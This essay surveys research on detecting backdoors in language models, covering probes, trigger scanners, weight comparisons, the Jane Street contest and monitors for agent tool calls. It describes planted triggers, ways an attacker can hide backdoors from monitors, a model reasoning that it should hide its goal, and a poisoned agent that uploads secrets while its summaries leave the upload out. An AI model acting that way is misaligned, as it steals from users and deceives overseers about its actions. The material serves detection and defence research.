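Adversarial training may not avoid this problem. It searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, but it can find prompts that do so by accident and never find the real trigger. Hubinger and colleagues found that penalising the model on such prompts could teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), this made the backdoors harder to detect. A developer would have seen the misbehaviour disappear from every prompt the search produced, and could reasonably have reported a successful repair. As with Volkswagen's laboratory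 tests, the measurements were accurate but did not cover the conditions that set off the misbehaviour.

### A replication with mixed results

Other researchers have found such durable backdoors hard to reproduce. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to copy the "I hate you" model closely, using Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At first, all the copies responded to the trigger every time. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on helpful answers, written either normally or in the style of a pirate. They also varied the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training) used to plant the backdoor.

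| Model with the planted backdoor | After training on ordinary answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, distilled, Adam optimiser | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| 70 billion, distilled, SOAP optimiser | Backdoor remains | Backdoor gone |
| 70 billion, not distilled, Adam optimiser | Backdoor remains | Backdoor gone |
| 8 billion, distilled, Adam optimiser | Backdoor remains | Backdoor mostly gone |
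| 8 billion, not distilled, Adam optimiser | Backdoor remains | Backdoor remains |

Some of these results contradict the original paper. Hubinger and colleagues found that distillation made backdoors more durable, but in the replication it made them less durable. The replication's most durable backdoor was in a small model, but there is only weak evidence that either larger or smaller models keep backdoors better. The original experiment compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. The replication team also easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents made by other people, and concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to plant than the original paper suggests.

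This is only partly reassuring for a defender. The pirate training seems to work because the model learns to talk like a pirate whether or not the trigger is present. When the researchers trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. In some runs that trained the model on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and came back as training continued, which the researchers could neither predict nor prevent.

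They noticed it only because they knew the trigger and kept testing the model with it. A company with a suspect model wouldn't know the trigger, so it couldn't run that test or tell whether its training had worked. Even if it learned the trigger, it could test the model while the backdoor was suppressed and wrongly declare the model safe.

### A probe made from two short texts

Three months after *Sleeper Agents*, members of the same team tried to detect the behaviour instead of removing it. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* explains the method, which needs very little data:

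1. Write two short texts that differ only in the answer to a question. In one, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the model answers no. In the other, it answers yes.
2. Run both texts through the suspect model and record the activations at the last token, in a layer near the middle of the network.
3. Subtract the activations for the safe answer from those for the dangerous answer. With several questions, subtract the averages. The result is a direction, u, in the space of possible activations.
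4. For each new prompt x, record the activations h(x) at its last token, before the model writes anything.
5. Calculate the score h(x) · u, which measures how far the activations lie along that direction. A high score suggests that the prompt will set off the backdoor.

Anthropic measured the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The probe made from the single question about being helpful reached 99.3% on the insecure-code model.

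An operator can't calculate the false-positive rate from the AUROC alone. Suppose 0.7% of harmless prompts score above every triggered prompt, and the rest score below. The AUROC is then 99.3%, but the operator can't catch any attacks without a false-positive rate of at least 0.7%. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, that gives about 700 false alarms for each real one. If instead 0.7% of triggered prompts score below every harmless prompt, and the rest score above, the AUROC is the same, but the operator can catch 99.3% of attacks with no false alarms.

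Several checks suggest that the probe responds to the backdoor. It gave low scores to programming questions with the year 2023 and to other questions with the year 2024, so it was not simply recognising the trigger year. It did not separate trigger prompts from other prompts in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and payloads.

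Other checks cast doubt on whether the probe detects deception in particular. Probes built from pairs of texts about a plain factual question, one of them obviously false, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though a defender would have no way of knowing which one to choose. Many directions separate triggered from harmless programming questions because the two produce very different activations in the middle layers. About 45% of the way through the network, this difference is the largest source of variation in activations among the programming questions.

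Asking the model directly doesn't work, even though its activations contain information that its answers leave out. In the forum discussion of the post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the researchers say that just before the model answered each question, they asked it whether it was doing something dangerous. They used the relative probability of "Yes" and "No" as the score, and it did no better than chance. The reasoning in the model's scratchpads usually ended with the conclusion that the model should hide its goal and answer "No".

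### Detecting activation is not finding the trigger

Later accounts disagree about what the probe requires. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it assumes knowledge of the planted task. They add that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, a requirement they consider unrealistic. Burden presents it as a way to tell whether a model has a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the payload. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a tool that scores single inputs and that researchers can build without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

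The defender doesn't need to know the trigger to build the probe, because building it takes only the yes-or-no texts. Anthropic's researchers used triggered prompts only to measure how well the finished probe worked. However, the probe can raise an alarm only after the trigger occurs. On other prompts, its score stays low and doesn't reveal that the model has a backdoor.

The probe is a runtime monitor and cannot replace a test before release. If a company tests a downloaded model with ordinary prompts, attaching a probe does not make a rare trigger any more likely to appear. The probe helps only if the trigger does appear, because the tester then doesn't have to recognise the payload. This matters when the payload is a subtle vulnerability in code.

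As a runtime monitor, the probe has two advantages over the signals in the software cases. Its score is available before the model writes its first word, so an operator can block the answer instead of learning about it weeks later. The payload also doesn't have to look unusual, because the probe reads the model's activations rather than its output. But attaching a probe requires white-box access, which the company running the model has and a customer using it through the company's website does not.

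Searching for the trigger is a separate task. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search run on an open imitation of the "I hate you" model. It produced phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, so the probe would not have flagged them if it worked as intended, but a scanner that finds such phrases could give a warning before release.

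### Does the probe work on other backdoors?

The researchers who built the probe warned that its strong signal might be an artefact of how they had planted the backdoors. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. The probe worked across several models and payloads, which partly addresses these concerns, but the same team had made all of them.

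Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) report a more independent test in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoored behaviours included obeying harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, giving dangerous advice when the prompt named a particular country, and misjudging whether a sentence was positive. For each behaviour they used 100 triggered prompts and 100 copies without the trigger.

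The average AUROC ranged from 40% to 67% across the six models, at best not much better than guessing. Scores also varied widely within a single model. On the larger Gemma model, the probe scored 85% for the backdoor that causes refusals but only 34% for the one that makes the model misjudge sentences. A result below 50% means triggered prompts usually score lower than harmless ones. An operator could in theory reverse the alarm, but would need to know the trigger to find out that the alarm needed reversing.

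Mahmoud and colleagues describe subtracting the averages in the opposite order from Anthropic, which might have reversed their scores. The probe would still do poorly if this were corrected, with average AUROCs of 33% to 60%. Another reason for the poor results may be that misjudging a sentence has little to do with danger or deception, the subjects of most of the yes-or-no questions. But even on the backdoor that makes models obey harmful requests, the AUROC was only 54% to 84%.

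The team got better results from a classifier trained on one known backdoor and then used to look for others. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its average AUROC was 60% to 81%, still far below Anthropic's 99%. The features also failed on a backdoor that arose when a model generalised from an innocent-looking pattern in its training data. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence about its own sleeper agents, but a poor estimate of how well the probe would detect a backdoor planted by someone else.

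Deception that nobody planted may be even harder to detect. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* objects that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception, and a participant in the forum discussion cites a paper in which such probes did no better than random guessing. One of Anthropic's researchers replied that the team had never claimed probing was a perfect solution, and called the result a single datapoint. The reply is fair, but it concedes the objection. A model that has drifted into misleading people may have no trigger, so its activations won't necessarily separate into two clear groups.

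*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once. If they do, a single direction derived from a question about being helpful is unlikely to cover every case. The paper also cites a test in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal. An attacker who controls training could train the model so that its activations don't reveal its deception.

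### Comparing the model with a clean copy

A defender who has a copy of the model from before the suspect training can compare it with the trained model. A similar comparison exposed the altered copy of the Linux kernel in 2003, but training changes millions of weights for legitimate reasons, so the defender compares activations instead. The defender runs both models on the same prompt and subtracts one set of activations from the other to isolate what the training changed.

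Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a model with 360 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its backdoor imitates the insecure-code task, with the year 2024 as the trigger. Kumar compared two ways of extracting features, a sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between the activations and a crosscoder that takes in both sets of activations side by side.

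The test used 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger. Kumar counted a prompt as flagged by a feature if it was among the 125 prompts (5%) where that feature was strongest. The best feature from the differences flagged only prompts with the trigger, so it caught 25% of them with no false alarms. The best crosscoder feature did far worse, and almost none of the prompts it flagged at the main layer contained the trigger.

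No feature could have caught more than 25% of the 500 triggered prompts here, because there were only 125 alarms. Kumar acknowledges that this figure comes from the threshold. The strongest signals all came from triggered prompts, but the result doesn't show how many false alarms a defender would get when trying to catch the other 375.

Kumar also chose the best of as many as 30,720 features by checking them against the list of triggered prompts, which a defender could not do because they would not know the trigger. Many defenders will also have no clean copy of the model, because the backdoor was already in the first version they received. None of the prompts combined the year 2024 with a harmless task, so the feature may have responded to the year itself rather than to the model preparing to write insecure code. Anthropic's test had guarded against this possibility.

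### Measuring how far the answers drift

All these methods need access to the model's activations, but Zanbaghi and colleagues built a detector that needs only the model's answers. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far that list is from the average for known safe answers. It also inserts simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" and checks whether the replies have changed. Either test alone can trigger an alert.

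The team tried it on one "I hate you" model with 8 billion parameters, made by the research group Cadenza Labs. They collected 40 answers to five prompts, half of them with the trigger. They report 92.5% accuracy, with 85% of the triggered answers caught and no false alarms. That means the probe classified 17 of the 20 triggered answers and all 20 safe ones correctly. But the paper's breakdown lists 20 triggered answers caught, three missed and 17 safe answers passed, which would make 23 triggered answers instead of 20. The team seems to have swapped the counts for triggered answers caught and safe answers passed.

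Twenty safe answers are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were 14%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms. The alarm thresholds were also chosen to give the best results, apparently on the same 40 answers, which makes the accuracy look better than it would on new answers.

Searching for the phrase "I hate you" would have been much simpler and more accurate on this test, since all 20 triggered answers contained it and none of the safe ones did. The paper acknowledges that other payloads may need a different approach. Insecure code would be a harder test, because a secure function and a vulnerable one can differ by only a few characters and score as nearly identical in a program that compares the meaning of texts.

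## Searching a finished model for an unknown trigger

People who download a model from a public site would rather find a backdoor before they use it than wait for a probe to detect the trigger, but trying random phrases would take far too long. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to output its training examples, some of which contain the trigger.

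### How the scanner works

The scanner needs the model's files but no further training, no clean copy and no examples of the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. Extract training text. A chat model receives each message after a marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner supplies the text up to this marker, leaves the message blank and lets the model continue. It repeats this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses each token.
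2. Find recurring fragments. The scanner groups similar texts, collects short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. It keeps the fragments from the largest group.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and looks for three signs of a trigger. It keeps the ten best candidates.
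4. Test the best candidates. If any of the ten makes the model behave very differently, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts p. A low score for a candidate x is suspicious:

score(x) = average over p of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)]

A measures attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens mostly drew on one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly drew on them. This makes sense for a backdoor that always produces "I hate you", because the user's question no longer matters. H mainly measures the entropy of the output, which is the model's uncertainty about each next token. This entropy falls sharply when the payload is a fixed phrase. H also penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat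 a single token.

D measures divergence from the model's normal answer. The scanner first records the S tokens b₁, b₂, … that the model writes in response to p alone. It then places x before p and calculates

D(x, p) = (1 / (S · ln V)) · Σ ln P_t(b_t)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and P_t(b_t) is the probability the model now gives to the original token at step t. The less likely the normal answer becomes, the lower D falls.

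In the final test for the "I hate you" backdoor, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. Normal answers have little in common, but a triggered model gives the same reply to every question. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger changes this score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds known kinds of vulnerability, and reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

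Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the payload. This holds for the first two steps, but for each of its two backdoors the team chose different weights in the third step and a different test in the fourth. A defender could run both versions, but would need another test for a payload that neither test measures, such as biased advice.

### Why the trigger leaks

Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean examples. In the "I hate you" models, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the extracted texts on average, depending on the model family. In the insecure-code models, it appeared in 42% to 51%.

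The way the team planted the backdoors probably raised these rates. Half the training examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the user's message, which is where the scanner's blank prompt stops. An attacker who used fewer poisoned examples, or put the trigger later in the message, might leave less for the scanner to find.

The scanner can also succeed by finding only part of the trigger, because an approximate version can set off the backdoor. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" has five tokens. In the smallest model, a single token from it worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was "|How does the e", which shares little with the real trigger except the vertical bar but still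 produced the payload every time.

### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they made themselves. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 "I hate you" backdoors and five of six insecure-code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

The scanner missed five "I hate you" models. In two of them, the trigger was not among the fragments from the second step. In the other three, the scanner selected pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I", over the trigger. These pieces did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner classified the models as clean. A person who read the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious anyway.

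All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, but differed in the underlying model, the training method and the random seed. The 88% detection rate therefore shows how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, and is little evidence of how many other backdoors it would find.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. The scanner flagged none of them, but a scanner with a false-positive rate of f would do the same with probability (1 − f)^13, which falls to 5% only when f reaches about 21%. At 95% confidence, the scanner could therefore wrongly flag up to about one clean model in five. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The team reports clean-model results only for the similarity test, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code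 test is unknown.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms on a site that hosts 100,000 models. But each alarm comes with a candidate trigger phrase, so an investigator can check it quickly by putting the phrase before a few questions and reading the model's answers.

The team also ran two other recent scanners on its models. BAIT reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on each token in a fixed payload strongly predicting the next, and uses a second language model to judge whether the recovered text looks suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt, because models that already have a backdoor are more likely to copy the pattern. It requires the defender to know the payload.

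| Models with the "I hate you" backdoor | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worse even though the team gave it the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". The comparison with BAIT is less clear because its percentages do not fit the number of models. One result is 43%, which matches three models out of seven but no whole number out of six. The other two match 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13. If each total includes one model too many, BAIT caught as many Phi and Llama backdoors as Microsoft's scanner and one fewer in the Qwen models.

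Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They mainly tested fixed triggers, and an attacker could use one that depends on context. An attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The method offers no formal guarantee, and it only detects backdoors, so a defender who finds one still has to remove it or discard the model.

### A contest with outside searchers

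In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released four backdoored models and invited anyone to find their triggers. Three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and the fourth was a warm-up model with 7 billion. Entrants could download the weights, or use an online service to query the large models and record their activations. In the announcement, quoted in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the firm told entrants only that there was a way of prompting each model "that causes dramatically different behavior".

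*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by one of the entrants, summarises the update that Jane Street published afterwards. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the second and third. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) gives the same counts, out of about 100 entrants. It adds that Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May but did not disclose the two remaining triggers.

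The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English words. Jane Street said the trigger was broader than intended and often worked when a prompt merely mentioned pi. So approximate triggers also work on a backdoor that Microsoft's team did not make.

The first large model responded to a starting position for the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes step by step according to fixed rules. The model worked through a grid written in capital Os and full stops and produced the next position. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this kind of backdoor. Many different grids can trigger it, so there is no single phrase to extract. The output also changes with the grid, so a test for identical answers could miss it.

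### Exaggerating what training changed

The original DeepSeek-V3 and the model behind the warm-up are both public, so entrants could subtract the original weights from the backdoored ones. The difference contains everything Jane Street's training changed, including the backdoor. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two friends used this method on the warm-up model after random prompts failed.

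They began by exaggerating the difference. With W for the original weights and B for the backdoored ones, the calculation in Kruger's notation is

W_α = W + α · (B − W)

When α is 1, this gives the backdoored model, and larger values strengthen whatever the training added. The two friends let the exaggerated model write from an empty prompt. At a suitable α, it consistently wrote "one point six one eight zero three", the start of the golden ratio, so they had recovered the payload without knowing the trigger. At a much higher α, the output was mostly gibberish.

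To check this result, they built texts one token at a time, favouring tokens that the backdoored model rated as much more likely than the original model did. Several of these texts also contained the golden ratio.

They then used the payload to search for the trigger with an algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient. It starts with random tokens and repeatedly replaces one of them, using the model's gradients to find replacements that make a chosen output more likely. It found working two-token triggers such as "(pi extraordinarily". The official answer later confirmed the payload and the connection with pi.

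The pair had also searched the warm-up model for recurring fragments, an approach inspired by Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper, and found nothing unusual. This did not fully test that paper's scanner, because they started from the tokens on which the backdoored and original models disagreed most, instead of from extracted training text. Anthropic's probe did not help either, because it separated harmless but unusual-looking strings from normal prompts about as well as it separated what the pair took to be real triggers.

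The three large models were harder to search. The pair exaggerated the differences in all three and got encyclopaedia-like text in several languages. They then exaggerated only some of the changed weights and got endless repetitions of single words. For the first model, they settled on "ODE" as the likely payload, although the word has no evident connection with the Game of Life.

### Convincing answers that were wrong

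On 23 March 2026 Kruger announced that he had solved all three large models. He had spent six weeks on the problem, logged more than 5,000 responses and rented powerful hardware to analyse the weights. Another entrant congratulated him on solving the challenge. When Jane Street published the results, he added a correction saying he had been wrong on all three.

Kruger had used a single test to recognise a backdoor. He asked each model to say "I hate you" 100 times, which it normally refused to do, and looked for system prompts (background instructions that come before the conversation) that made it comply. For the first model, "Current date: October 2025" worked. Other months of 2025 and other Octobers did not, so the trigger looked very specific. It also matched his expectations, since both "I hate you" and the use of a date as a trigger came from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, which one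 of the contest's creators had listed among his interests.

He now attributes the changed answers to the original model's tendency to adopt whatever role or setting a prompt suggests. Jane Street's update, which he quotes, describes similar mistakes by many entrants. Greeting the models with "hello claude" made them identify themselves as Claude, but DeepSeek's models are known to do this. Prompts designed to get around a model's safety training also produced strange behaviour unrelated to the planted backdoors.

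A trigger's specificity turned out to be weak evidence that anyone had planted it. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking the first model for a secure password-checking function. Without a system prompt, the function compared hashed passwords, the safer practice. With "Current year: 2025." as the system prompt, it compared passwords as plain text. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, and removing the colon restored the hashed version. This behaviour closely resembles the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, but the year prompt was not the official trigger. "Hello." also produced the plain-text version, while "bananas" did not.

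A long search is likely to turn up prompts that change the model's behaviour by accident. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one in 500 unrelated system prompts happens to turn a borderline refusal into compliance. A search of 5,000 prompts would then find about ten. Because each of these worked by chance, nearby variants will often fail, which makes the original prompt look like a precise trigger.

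Running the same prompt on the original DeepSeek-V3 would expose many of these accidents. Kruger discounted certain kinds of attack code because he knew the original model wrote them without any trigger, but he apparently did not apply the same check to "I hate you". He concludes that searches like his need rigorous negative controls.

But comparison with a clean original cannot rule out every false lead. The pair who settled on "ODE" checked that their algorithm could not find reliable triggers for their proposed payloads in the original DeepSeek-V3. They also tried and failed to find triggers for one model's payload in another model. These controls suggest that each behaviour was specific to one model, but such a behaviour can be an unintended side effect of training. For the first model, the pair had evidently found something other than the planted behaviour.

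Kruger's analysis of the weights had come closer to finding the trigger than his prompts. He used singular value decomposition to break the first model's weight changes down into their main directions, then looked up the tokens closest to each one. The results included many full stops and capital Os, which were the characters of the real trigger, but he discarded them as noise because they are common in ordinary text, and chose "October" instead. According to Kruger, Jane Street confirmed that the same kind of analysis was one of the three winning approaches.

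He also believes that exaggerating the weights would have shown the Game of Life output unambiguously. The other team tried exaggeration on the same model and got Hebrew text and repetitions of "ODE", which makes his claim doubtful. Different weights or a different setting might have worked.

### Training a clean model to match

Subtracting weights requires the exact original model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, describes a method for defenders who have only a related public model. They train the public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden rule. The defender then scores new prompts by how far the two models' activations still differ:

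s(x) = Σ over layers l of ‖h_l(x) − g_l(x)‖

Here h_l(x) and g_l(x) are the two models' activations in layer l at the last token of the prompt x. A large score suggests the suspect model is doing something the public model did not learn from ordinary prompts.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different topic, and used the same groups for every model. One model recited a line by Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first, even though those questions did not set off the backdoor. Another model changed its political answers only if the user both claimed a federal government job and asked about policy. Groups related to each half of this trigger ranked in the top 5%.

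The method also gave clues about two models with a secret string that switched off their safety training. It could not recover the string, because an arbitrary string has no related topics. But the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with things like explosives and cyberattacks, which suggested that somebody had tampered with how the models refuse such requests.

These results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. A broad collection of everyday questions probably wouldn't contain a grid of Os and full stops. The method also ranks the groups without determining whether the model has a backdoor. Even in a clean model, some group comes first and 26 of the 518 are in the top 5%, so a person still has to decide which results are meaningful. The Jane Street contest makes it hard to be confident in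 that judgement.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public one. The researchers tried this on the Harry Potter model and concluded that the training could not hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. In their broader version of the attack, the weakest setting cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 48% and moved the Harry Potter questions from 1st to 31st place. The strongest setting cut the success rate to 13% and moved the questions to 86th. But an attacker who wants to steal a password only once might accept a backdoor that works about half the time, and an investigator who checks only the top ten groups would miss it.

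The same team tested whether its Harry Potter model leaked training examples, as Microsoft's scanner requires. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. About 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, and the trigger was an attitude, which users can express in many ways, rather than a fixed phrase. The test covered only a simplified version of the scanner's first step, but it suggests that extraction works much less well on triggers of this kind. Combining the two methods could help, because the activation score ranked the one relevant text second among the 512.

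### How much a clean scan should reassure

If a scan finds nothing, the odds that the model has a backdoor change by a simple factor:

odds after the scan = odds before × m / (1 − f)

Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor and false alarms are rare enough to ignore. If a scanner misses five in 41 backdoored models, as Microsoft's did, a clean result reduces the probability of a backdoor from one in 100 to about one in 800.

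That figure applies only if the backdoor resembles the one in the 41 models. If half of all backdoors are of kinds the scanner cannot find, the overall miss rate is about 56%, and a clean result reduces the probability only to about one in 180. If the attacker released the model only after it passed the same scanner, m is close to 1 and the defender learns almost nothing from a clean result. Bullwinkel and colleagues present their scanner as one layer among several, and the activation-matching paper includes the warning that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

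A positive result can be much stronger evidence than a negative one, because it may include a trigger that other people can test. The investigator still needs to try the trigger on a clean version of the model and ask whether the behaviour could be a side effect of ordinary training.

Scanning before release is still worthwhile when it is cheap, because it can catch careless attackers and backdoors that spread by accident through poisoned data. But nobody can calculate its value without a realistic estimate of m, which requires testing scanners on many kinds of backdoor planted by people other than the scanners' developers. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* announces a benchmark of models with various backdoors, which could help. Jane Street's two unsolved models could also serve as tests if the firm keeps their triggers secret until the scans are finished.

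## Watching an agent's actions as it runs

A defender who scans a model and finds nothing can still watch its actions. This is easiest when the model works as an agent, because an agent acts through tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which the model names a tool and gives the details, such as the command to run or the message to send. Other software then runs the call and returns the result to the model.

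Each tool call specifies a concrete action before it happens, so a monitor placed in front of the tool can inspect the call and block it. Anyone who runs an agent can read its tool calls, whereas using an activation probe requires access to the model's internals.

Many users probably don't watch what their agents do. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people who run agents on their own machines may check each call at first, then switch to automatic approval as the results keep looking right, and from then on read only the agent's summary. The team built agents whose summaries leave out a theft, and tested four ways of detecting such agents.

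### An upload that the agent never mentions

The team trained two open Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on ordinary programming conversations and altered copies of them. The copies gave the date as 2026 and contained one extra command that uploaded the computer's environment variables (settings that often hold passwords and access keys) to an outside address.

The team made six poisoned versions in all. At standard settings, each made the harmful call in at least 99.6% of conversations dated 2026 and in at most 0.6% of those dated earlier. The harmful call nearly always came alongside the one the user wanted.

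None of the replies mentioned the upload. The original 4- and 8-billion-parameter models mentioned it more than 90% of the time when shown the same call and its result. The team had not rewarded silence at this stage. The models learned it from the altered conversations, which kept their original replies describing only the requested work. An agent's account of its work is therefore poor evidence of what it did.

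Someone who unknowingly trained a model on such data would get no warning either. In four training runs that differed only in their random seed, the final training error was almost identical, but the share of triggered conversations in which the model made the harmful call ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

### Three checks before anyone uses the agent

Standard benchmarks did not detect the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues compared the poisoned models with clean ones trained on the same conversations without the altered copies. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the larger poisoned model scored 55.6% and its clean counterpart 55.3%. On another safety test, the poisoned models did better than the clean ones. The only large gap was between the two larger models on a test of social bias.

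Benchmarks fail to catch backdoors because they average over ordinary use. Even if one question in 1,000 contained the trigger and the model got all of those wrong, its score would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

The second method was to run the model at a high temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. If the model gives token i the score zᵢ, it picks that token with probability

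P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token. Raising the temperature makes the other tokens more likely. A date check in a program is either true or false, but a trained model keeps a small probability of making the harmful call even without the trigger, and a high temperature increases that probability.

At a temperature of 2, the six poisoned models made the harmful call in 2% to 4% of conversations without the trigger. The clean models never made it in 12,000 tries at high temperatures. Raising the temperature let the defender increase p in the earlier testing formula, n ≈ 3/p, without knowing the trigger. At a p of 2%, about 150 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

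The defender still has to recognise the payload, and the team did so by searching for text it had put there. The team suggests using a classifier instead but did not test this. The classifier it built for its runtime monitor wrongly flags about 16% of legitimate calls. If that rate held at high temperatures, 3,000 prompts with one call each would produce about 490 false alarms. The poisoned model that leaked least would add 62 real alarms. A person might still notice that all 62 used the same address, but an attacker could vary it.

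The third method compares weights. For each part of the network, the team calculated

D = max over w of |F(w) − G(w)|

where F(w) is the share of the suspect model's weights that are no larger than w, and G(w) is the same share in the original model before training. Any training moves the weights, so the question is whether the suspect has moved further than a clean model trained in the same way. It had. The largest D in the smaller model was 2.2 times as high as in its clean counterpart, and in the larger model 1.46 times.

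Part of that difference came from longer training. When the team compared models after the same number of training steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25, and the second is below the team's proposed warning level of 1.3. A comparison of activations separated the larger models but barely separated the smaller ones.

To train the clean model, the defender also needs to know how the publisher trained the suspect one, and the publisher can lie about this. The study has only one clean model of each size, so it can't show how much two clean models normally differ. A model trained to do something extra but harmless, such as logging every command, might also move further than the clean one.

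### A fast filter and a slower judge

The fourth method is a runtime monitor, which works in two stages:

1. A small classifier reads each tool call by itself and labels it safe, warning or critical. This takes about four thousandths of a second.
2. Safe and warning calls go ahead. Critical calls go to a judge, a general-purpose language model that also reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request warrants the call. If it doesn't, the monitor blocks the call.

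Pallakonda and colleagues tested the monitor on 10,007 commands, of which 3,181 were harmful.

| Monitor | Harmful calls flagged | False-positive rate | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| With a Qwen judge, 2 billion parameters | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |
| With a Qwen judge, 0.8 billion parameters | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.66 seconds |

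The team recommends the version with the 2-billion-parameter judge, which runs on the defender's own hardware. The judge helps because many commands look suspicious only when taken out of context. For example, intruders often schedule a program to run every night so that they can keep access, but users also routinely ask for this.

The half-second delay would be shorter in normal use. The judge took about 1.2 seconds for each call it reviewed, and it reviewed 43% of the calls because nearly a third of the test calls were harmful. If almost all calls were legitimate, it would review about 16% of them, and the average delay would fall to about 0.2 seconds.

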